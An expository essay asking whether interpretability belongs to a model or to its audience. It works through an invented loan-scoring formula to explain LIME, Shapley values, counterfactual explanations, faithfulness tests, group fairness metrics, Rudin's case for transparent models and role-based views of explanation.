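# Whether interpretability belongs to a model or to the questions people ask of it

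## Background: one loan model, its explanations and its fairness metrics

Interpretability is, roughly, how well people can understand a machine-learning model (a program that a computer fits to past data) or its outputs. Researchers disagree about what it is a property of. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat it as a property of a model, defined as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, so it depends on the observer's task and background knowledge.

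A small invented example gives the two sides something to disagree about. A bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 40 + 6 × income − 4 × debt

Income and debt are in units of $10,000, and the bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The average applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 3, and so scores 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, just below the cutoff. Another applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 5, and so scores 40 + 24 − 20 = 44. The bank rejects this applicant too.

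The applicant wants to know what would have got the loan approved. The developer who built the model wants to know what it relies on. A loan officer, who has to sign off on the decision, wants to know whether to trust this score, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank treats women worse than men. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the same four roles and presents an IBM software toolkit that matches explanation methods to their different needs. A follow-up, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), describes a credit demonstration built on the same idea. A visitor who picks the role of data scientist gets a readable model of the system's overall behaviour, and one who picks the bank customer gets a justification of a single result. Zhong observes that the same rejected applicant may want to know why the lender said no, whether the decision was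 fair and what could change it.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

The loan formula is a transparent model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow directly. Anyone can check the 44 with basic arithmetic. Arya and colleagues call such models "directly interpretable" and give a small decision tree as their example. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

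A model that combines hundreds of decision trees, or a neural network with millions of parameters, has no formula that a person could work through in the same way. People usually use post-hoc explanation for such models, applying a separate method after training to explain them. The explanation may be global, covering the model's overall behaviour, or local, covering one prediction. The developer in the example mostly needs a global explanation and the applicant a local one.

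Post-hoc methods are common in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two British regulators, published a survey of financial firms' use of AI in November 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, 81% of the respondents that used AI also used some explainability method. The most popular methods were feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs, and Shapley values.

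### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model at all, so it needs no access to the model's insides. Someone only has to be able to feed in inputs and read off outputs. The procedure takes the case in question and generates many variations on it, then runs each variation through the model. It gives more weight to the variations that lie close to the original case. Finally it fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a handful of terms, to the weighted results, and the coefficients of this simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

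$$
\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)
$$

where *f* is the original model, π<sub>x</sub> is the weighting by closeness to the case *x*, the first term measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the weighted samples, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, for instance on the number of terms.

In one of the paper's examples, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's high accuracy depended on an accident of the data, which a developer could not have discovered from the accuracy figure alone.

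LIME adds little to the loan model's formula, because a straight-line fit to samples that vary income and debt around the rejected applicant recovers the same weights, 6 and −4. If the model were curved, the fitted line would be accurate near this applicant but might be badly wrong for someone with three times the income. LIME remains among the most prominent methods of its kind, but *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists problems with its fidelity to the model and with its stability. Researchers have proposed so many repaired versions that choosing among them is now difficult too.

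### Shapley values: dividing up the gap from a baseline

LIME's coefficients are one kind of attribution, a number meant to measure how much an input feature contributed to an output. The most widely studied attributions come from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP, the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the input features as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a baseline, which is a reference case or population.

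The calculation needs a score for every partial combination of features. Take the average applicant as the baseline, and let *v*(*S*) be the score when the features in the set *S* have the rejected applicant's values and the others have the average applicant's. With no features switched the score is 58. Switching income alone gives 40 + 24 − 12 = 52, switching debt alone gives 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, and switching both gives 44. The Shapley value of feature *i* is then

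$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]
$$

where *N* is the set of all features and *d* is their number. The square bracket holds the change in score when feature *i* joins the features already switched. The fraction looks forbidding, but Sarpong and Commey give it a plain reading: it is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* if the features switch over one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes, taken over all possible orders.

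Two features can be switched in two orders. If income switches first, the score goes from 58 to 52 and then to 44, which gives −6 for income and −8 for debt. If debt switches first, the score goes from 58 to 50 and then to 44, and each feature's change is the same as before because the formula adds its terms. Averaging over the orders matters once features interact. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies its two inputs, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0 for each. Whichever input switches second produces the whole change from 0 to 1, so each input's average over the two orders is one half.

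Lundberg and Lee derive a shortcut for linear models, assuming the features are independent. It multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

- Income: 6 × (4 − 5) = −6
- Debt: −4 × (5 − 3) = −8
- Sum: −14

The sum equals 44 − 58 because Shapley values always add up to the output minus the baseline output, a property called efficiency (also completeness or local accuracy). This makes them attractive to anyone who wants a full account of a score. Here, though, they account for the 14 points between the rejected applicant and the average applicant, who would not have got the loan either, not the 16 points between the rejected applicant and the pass mark. A different baseline would change the attributions.

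The weights and the Shapley values also rank the features differently. Income matters more according to the weights, because one unit of income moves the score by 6 points and one unit of debt moves it by only 4. Debt matters more according to the Shapley values, because this applicant is two units from the average on debt and only one on income. Both correctly describe the same formula. A developer who asks how sensitive scores are to each input needs the weights, while someone who asks why this person scored below the average needs the Shapley values.

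An exact calculation must evaluate every subset of the features, which means four subsets here and more than a million with twenty features. Software therefore samples some of the orders or uses the structure of particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. This matters to lenders because US law requires them to state their principal reasons for denying credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking those reasons with a version of the Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this procedure in detail.

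### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, so it is a more direct guide to what the applicant can do than any of these numbers. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of someone who was refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and who would have got it with £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and see what to change for a better result next time. As the title suggests, a lender can serve these aims without revealing how the model works inside, which matters to companies that regard their models as trade secrets.

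The loan applicant's score reaches 60 if debt falls from 5 to 1 with income fixed at 4, or if income rises from 4 to about 6.7 with debt fixed at 5. It also reaches exactly 60 if both change, for example to an income of 5 and a debt of 2.5. Infinitely many combinations give this score, so a lender has to choose which to report.

Wachter and colleagues' ideal is the "closest possible world", the smallest change that produces the desired result. But which change is smallest depends on the measure. If the measure is the total number of dollars moved, the best option is to raise income alone, by about 2.7 units. If it is straight-line distance on a chart of income against debt, the best option is to raise income by about 1.8 and lower debt by about 1.2. An applicant with a fixed salary and some savings may find it easier to pay off debt than to follow either recommendation. Wachter and colleagues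 do not prescribe a measure, but they suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen based on what the person can change.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is of little use to the loan officer if it misdescribes the model. How accurately an explanation describes what the model does is usually called its faithfulness. The loan formula is a completely faithful explanation of itself. A short explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out, and Ribeiro and colleagues accepted in their LIME paper that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. They settled for accuracy on inputs close to the case being explained. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued more generally that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because no explanation may be able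 to meet a yes-or-no standard.

The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because the same explanation can pass one test and fail another. One test, infidelity, multiplies each attribution by a change in the corresponding input, adds up the results and compares the total with the actual change in the score. In the loan model, the weights 6 and −4 pass this test with no error. The Shapley values −6 and −8 fail it, because the test treats the −6 as meaning that an extra unit of income would lower the score by 6 points, when it would raise it by 6. Yet the same two values divide up the 14-point gap from the average exactly. Whether they are faithful therefore depends on whether they are read as the effects of changing each input or as each input's share of that gap.

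Explanations that only name a feature have the same problem. Suppose another lender rejects anyone whose income is below 4.5 or whose debt is above 4. The applicant fails on both counts, and the lender gives debt as the reason. If we keep the applicant's debt but replace their income with the average of 5, the lender still rejects them, so debt is sufficient for the rejection. If we instead keep their income and replace their debt with the average of 3, the lender still rejects them, so the rejection did not depend on debt. The explanation would therefore do well on a test of sufficiency but badly on a test that removes the named feature.

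Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard versions of these three tests can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They reconstruct eight published tests in a common notation and conclude that all eight are based on accuracy about the model's behaviour, but differ in the claim they attach to an explanation and in which comparisons they treat as relevant to that claim. They argue that the use of the explanation has to determine these choices. Their argument is about attributions and lists of selected features, and may not apply to every kind of explanation.

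Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not give the loan officer everything needed to decide whether to trust the score. The −8 for debt describes the formula exactly, and would do so even if debt had no bearing on whether people repay. The officer also needs to know whether past applicants with similar scores repaid their loans. Arya and colleagues therefore steer their loan officer towards a method that retrieves similar past applicants.

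### Group fairness metrics

The formula alone cannot answer the regulator's question, which is about a population. The inputs do not include sex, but that does little to show that the model is fair. If the women who apply earn less on average than the men, each unit of difference in average income adds 6 points to the gap between their average scores. Income would then be a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness" for this reason.

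A group fairness metric is a statistic of outcomes or errors that one compares between groups. The metrics below need no access to the formula or to the applicants' features, only each person's group, the bank's decision and whether the person repays. In that respect they differ from attributions, although analysts can split those by group as well. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply and that 50 in each group would repay. (A real bank learns this only about the people it lends to; the table assumes that the regulator knows it for everyone.)

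| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Approved | 40 | 60 |
| Approved and repay | 35 | 45 |
| Approved and default | 5 | 15 |
| **Approval rate** | 40% | 60% |
| **Approval rate among repayers** | 70% | 90% |
| **Approval rate among defaulters** | 10% | 30% |
| **Repayment rate among the approved** | 87.5% | 75% |

Demographic parity holds when the model's outputs have the same distribution in both groups. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal approval rates, and the bank's rates differ by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to the metric because it doesn't depend on who repays. The bank could reach parity by approving 20 more women who would all default. It would then approve 60 men and 60 women, but the rejected women who would have repaid would still have no loan.

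Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same chance of approval among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. The bank meets neither condition. It approves 70% of the women and 90% of the men who would repay, and 10% of the women and 30% of the men who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay.

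Predictive parity starts from the decision and compares the outcomes that follow. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines it for scores that predict reoffending. It holds when people who score above the threshold are equally likely in each group to have the predicted outcome. For the bank, that means equal repayment rates among approved applicants. Here the gap is reversed, with 87.5% for women and 75% for men. The bank might argue that this shows its approvals of women are, if anything, more reliable. A critic might reply that approved women repay more often because the bank demanded more of them. The repayment rate alone doesn't show which is right, because it averages over everyone approved, including people far above the pass mark. A stricter criterion, listed as sufficiency in *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), also compares rejected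 applicants. Of the 60 women the bank rejected, 15 (25%) would have repaid, compared with 5 of the 40 rejected men (12.5%).

When repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity generally cannot all hold at once. Chouldechova derives part of this conflict from an equation that ties the quantities together. In the terms of the loan example it reads

$$
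\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}
$$

where *p* is the share of the group that repays, PPV is the repayment rate among the approved, and TPR and FPR are the approval rates among repayers and defaulters. Suppose that two groups have the same PPV of 75% and the same TPR of 90%, but that half of one group repays and only 40% of the other. The equation then fixes the FPR at 30% in one group and 20% in the other, so predictive parity has ruled out equalized odds. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state probabilities, where the only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal rates in both groups.

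The equation applies to a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no tool that satisfied predictive parity could also have had equal error rates. The bank in the example did not face this conflict, because half of each group repays. It could have satisfied all three criteria by approving 50 women and 50 men, with 40 repayers among each 50.

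## The case that interpretability belongs to the model

People who call the loan formula interpretable usually mean that anyone can see how it works, whatever they want to know about it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this transparency and distinguishes three senses of the word. Lipton doubted many of the claims researchers made for simple models, but the loan formula is transparent in all three senses.

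A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. Scoring the rejected applicant took two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. A decision tree can be too big to understand as a whole but still quick to follow for one case, because each case uses a single path from the root to a leaf.

Decomposability means each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. In the loan formula, the 6 is the number of points an applicant gains for each extra $10,000 of income.

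Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Suppose the bank chose its weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors on past loans. This problem has a single solution unless income and debt are perfectly correlated, so anyone with the same data would get the same weights. Lipton pointed out that training deep neural networks had no such guarantee.

These standards do not depend on what anyone wants to ask. People still affect them a little, because "reasonable time" is subjective, but the limits of human capacity also limit how much people can disagree about which models qualify.

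### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use transparent models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that people build to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.

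If a readable explanation agreed with a black box on every possible input, nobody would need the black box, because the explanation would make the same predictions. So if the black box is needed, the explanation must disagree with it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs is wrong about it on the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is in that 10%.

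Rudin adds that two models can agree on nearly every prediction and still calculate them differently. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and leave out race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would be a false account of the calculation. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

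Rudin also has practical objections. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. (If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.) A judge who wants to consider another factor, such as the seriousness of the current crime, also needs to know whether the score already includes it. The COMPAS score does not, and she suspects that many judges are unaware of this.

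The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model, and weaker against a single true statement about one. For example, "You would have got the loan with a debt of $10,000" is either true or false of the bank's model, however complicated the model is. Sokol and Vogt (2023) make this point about counterfactual explanations in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, describing them as truthful but partial. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would alter the decision is not the same for everybody, and knowing it does not help a decision-maker combine the score with outside information.

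### Three rules that match COMPAS

Rudin's conclusion also depends on accuracy. If a hospital's black box detected many more cancers than any transparent model, few patients would want the hospital to give it up. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and her best-known example is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida:

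1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the rule list *f* that minimises

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)
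$$

The first term is the share of the *n* training cases that the list gets wrong, size(*f*) is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point. For the Florida data, CORELS took less than a minute to find the list with the lowest total and prove that it was the lowest.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, who developed CORELS, compared its accuracy with that of COMPAS in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). They divided ProPublica's data into ten parts, and for each part they learned a rule list from the other nine and tested it on the one left out. The lists' predictions were correct for 66.5% of people on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across the ten tests. When they counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction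 of reoffending, COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the difference is too small to favour either.

Like COMPAS, the rules wrongly flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white ones. But anyone who reads the rules can see that this disparity must come from age, sex and prior offences, because they use nothing else.

The comparison is weaker evidence about complex machine learning than people sometimes assume, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin writes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. A competition that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018 is closer to the loan example. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the data, and a team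 that submitted one won a prize.

In another of Rudin's projects, transparency improved accuracy. Her team was predicting electrical failures in New York, including manhole fires, from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading its simple models, discussing them with engineers and correcting the data.

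Rudin proposes that the law forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Why accurate simple models often exist

One might suspect that Rudin chose favourable examples. Her general argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. In symbols, the set is

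$$
R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}
$$

where *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L* is a model's error, *f*\* is the best model and ε is the loss of accuracy that one is willing to accept.

Suppose the bank's most accurate formula multiplies income by 6.13 and debt by −3.87, and its predictions are wrong for 20% of past borrowers. People with the same income and debt sometimes repay and sometimes default, so no formula based on these two inputs could predict every outcome correctly. Rounding the weights to 6 and −4 changes only a few decisions and might raise the error to 20.2%. If the bank accepts up to half a percentage point more error, the rounded formula is in the Rashomon set, and it is easier to use.

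Semenova, Rudin and Parr generalised this idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). If each model is a point, with similar models close together, a large Rashomon set may contain a whole ball of models around some complicated one. Simple models can often approximate complicated ones closely, and any simple model inside the ball is also in the Rashomon set. The proof therefore requires a large enough set and simple models that approximate well. It does not provide a method for finding the simple model, which can be a hard computational problem.

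Noise in the outcomes is one reason for a large set of good models. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models tend to fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases. Developers respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those are about equally good. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and colleagues found on 19 datasets that the share of good models fell as they allowed deeper trees and more complex linear models.

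In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restricts the argument to noisy problems in which simple models can approximate complex ones well enough. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not a noisy problem, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that this is why very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. A summary of the research in *Falling Trees* (2026) likewise describes the proofs as applying to "noisy tabular data", meaning data in rows and columns, such as loan records.

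The argument also depends on what counts as simple. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 tabular datasets, and its best linear model has an average rank of 35.6, against 8.5 for the leading neural network. Rudin also counts carefully optimised decision trees and additive models as simple, so this result is weaker evidence against her argument than it would be if she meant only linear models. An additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve that a person can plot and read. The curve for income, for example, might show that it matters a great deal up to some level and hardly at all beyond it.

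The extra flexibility improves accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) tested several kinds of transparent model on six datasets. On health survey data about diabetes, a linear model scored 0.825 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An additive model scored 0.829, and one that also included joint effects of pairs of features scored 0.831. For bike rentals, the same three kinds of model had typical errors of 142, 100 and 49. A bank whose data resembled the diabetes survey would lose almost no accuracy by choosing a linear model, but a bike-rental company would lose a lot.

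Koike adds that the more accurate models, though called transparent, are hard to understand in practice. Each pair of features has its own contour map, and the maps are so irregular that people cannot interpret them or check them against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative allows only a smooth hill or valley for each pair. With 15 of these shapes, the error on bike rentals was 66, well below that of the ordinary additive model but above the 49 of the version with irregular maps. So even among models that people call transparent, the more accurate ones can be harder to read.

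Language is the hardest case for Rudin's position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to build in interpretability by fixing a library of concepts before training and forcing the model to express its output through them. The paper also notes that when the Rashomon set is large, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many. Another training run might produce an equally accurate model with different attributions.

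### Simple kinds of model can be hard to follow

Lipton anticipated Koike's complaint by denying that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. Nobody can hold a linear model with 10,000 inputs in mind, and a small neural network may be easier to follow. Decomposability can fail even when the model is short, because developers often have to feed a linear model heavily processed inputs to make it accurate. If the bank replaced income with "the logarithm of income divided by the regional median, averaged over three years and capped", the formula would still have two terms, but the meaning of its weights would be far less obvious. A neural network can often work with the raw figures, so at least its inputs are easy to understand.

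Weights can also mislead people who think they understand them. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in these groups may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) therefore grants that a linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but not that it explains how the world works.

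Interpretability could still belong to the model despite this objection, since the number of inputs and the way the developer processed them are also facts about the model. But one has to examine the particular model, because one can infer very little about its interpretability from the label "linear" or "tree."

### Clear models and missed errors

Experiments with users pose a more serious challenge. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

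In the main design, the researchers randomly varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its weights or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves.

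The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom without accounting for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three, so it priced such an apartment far too high. One might expect someone who understood the model to notice this and give a lower estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better than the others at guessing its predictions, so in Lipton's terms it was more simulatable. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

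| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature models only; half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning; no significant difference with it |

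Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload led people who were busy with the weights to overlook the strange apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because pointing out the oddity removed the disadvantage. It also stopped asking participants to guess the model's prediction, so an earlier guess could not have raised their final estimate. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), a later experiment on a related task, found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people could tell which of two models was more accurate.

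The participants were members of the public recruited online, and all used one kind of model on one task. Loan officers with years of practice might do better. Still, the results count against inferring from a model's structure that people will use it well, because the same visible weights helped people do one thing and made another harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that user behaviour, rather than model builders' intuitions, should determine what counts as interpretable.

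### Answers that anyone can work out

Defenders can reply that the researchers used the model's transparency to design their test cases. They read the weight on bathrooms, saw that it would cause errors for apartments with too many of them, and chose such apartments for the test. The researchers acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box. The weights showed where the model would go wrong, even though most participants were not looking for that information.

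In the same way, the loan formula and some arithmetic are enough to answer the applicant's and the developer's questions, without LIME, SHAP or any other separate explainer. A regulator who also has the average income and debt of female and male applicants can calculate the gap in their average scores. Such answers are not easy to find in a large neural network, even with all its weights, which is why some researchers try to reverse-engineer networks.

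Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They count one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer that question for the first class. One such question is how few inputs someone would have to change to reverse a decision, when every input is a yes or a no. For a linear model, a computer can calculate how far each change would move the score towards the decision threshold, then make the changes from largest to smallest until the decision flips. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve it efficiently in every case, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do.

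| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams (a generalisation of trees) | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible cases would the model approve? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

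None of the questions is easier to answer for neural networks than for the other models, which supports the common belief that neural networks are less interpretable. But one question is easier for linear models and another is easier for decision diagrams, so neither of those two is more interpretable overall. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and it measures how much work a computer must do, not how well a person understands the model.

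In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove that the smallest-change question is easy for additive models whose curves are smooth splines. When each curve is a neural network or a set of boosted trees, the question is easy if every input has only a few possible values and hard if the inputs can vary freely. With smooth curves, Shapley values are easy to compute for a score but hard for the yes-or-no decision based on it. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that some questions are harder to answer for ensembles of decision trees or linear models than for a single tree or linear model.

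So people may need software to answer some questions even about a transparent model. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a decision tree too large for anyone to understand as a whole. A program can still follow one applicant's path through it and print the few conditions that led to the rejection. That program is a kind of explainer, but it copies the conditions directly from the tree instead of approximating the tree with a second model.

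## The case that interpretability depends on the audience

A printout of the conditions behind a rejection helps only someone who can understand it. Two applicants may get the same line from the same tree, "debt-to-income ratio above 0.4", and only one may immediately know what it means. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) propose asking to whom a system is interpretable instead of whether it is. They define interpretability as the degree to which someone gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in what it reveals about its workings and training data. Transparency is their term for how much the system reveals, which is a fact about the system.

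Someone who thinks interpretability belongs to the model could accept all this and say they had meant transparency. Supporters of the audience view therefore have to show that differences between people matter enough to be part of the definition.

### Six roles around one loan model

Tomsett and colleagues begin with people's roles. One of their scenarios is a loan application, and their scheme applies to the bank's formula as follows.

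| Role | In the loan example | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The developers, and the company that owns the model | To improve the model |
| Operators | Staff who enter the applicant's data and pass on the result | To enter the right data and answer queries about the output |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the rule of approving at 60 | To make good lending decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To know the reason, and to challenge or change the decision |
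| Data-subjects | Past borrowers whose records the developer used to fit the weights | To know how their data affects decisions about others, or to have it deleted |
| Examiners | The financial regulator or ombudsman | To check that the system complies with the rules |

One person can have several roles. A loan officer who only communicates the result is an operator, but one who can overrule the score is also an executor.

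Some people, such as the past borrowers, may learn little from a transparent formula. If one of them asks the bank to delete their record, the weights stay at 6 and −4 until the developer fits the model again, so the deletion has no immediate effect on decisions. If the bank instead compared each applicant with the most similar past borrowers, deleting a record could change decisions at once. To learn when a deletion could affect decisions, the borrower has to ask how the bank built and maintains the model, which the formula doesn't show. Zhong likewise warns that a transparent model does not automatically meet the recipient's need.

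Helping one role understand a model may also harm another. An applicant who knows the formula could move debt to an account that the bank does not check, so the bank may want its staff to understand the model better than its customers do. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes another conflict, in which auditors and regulators want rigorous formal documentation and end users want something simple.

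### What each person needs to know

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts the same six roles and asks what knowledge each one requires. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined a system as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be things the person could cite to explain what the system did. On this definition, a system is opaque only relative to a person, and which elements are relevant depends on that person's job.

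Zednik's examples also come from a bank. To operate the system, a teller has to know that dates of birth are entered with the year first. The person who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator needs to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. An engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know what categories it has formed internally. The model might, for instance, combine several inputs into a category like "foolhardy" and apply it to an applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme. Any of these people could know what the other three need and still be unable to do their own job.

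To generalise from such cases, Zednik borrows four questions from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science:

- **What** does the system do, meaning which outputs does it give for which inputs? Operators mostly need this.
- **Why** is that behaviour appropriate, given the regularities in the world that it tracks? Executors, examiners, applicants and past borrowers mostly need this.
- **How** does the system get from input to output? Creators need this.
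- **Where** in the hardware does it happen? Creators sometimes need this too, and a past borrower may want to know which country stores their data.

On this view, most people involved with the loan model need to know how its inputs and outputs relate to actual incomes, debts and defaults, and don't need to look inside it.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, thinks a model's inner workings can still be relevant to applicants. An applicant may ask only about the decision, but a good answer may have to mention the model or its training. For example, if the developer trained the model on loans from a recession, that could be part of the reason for the rejection.

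### Goals instead of jobs

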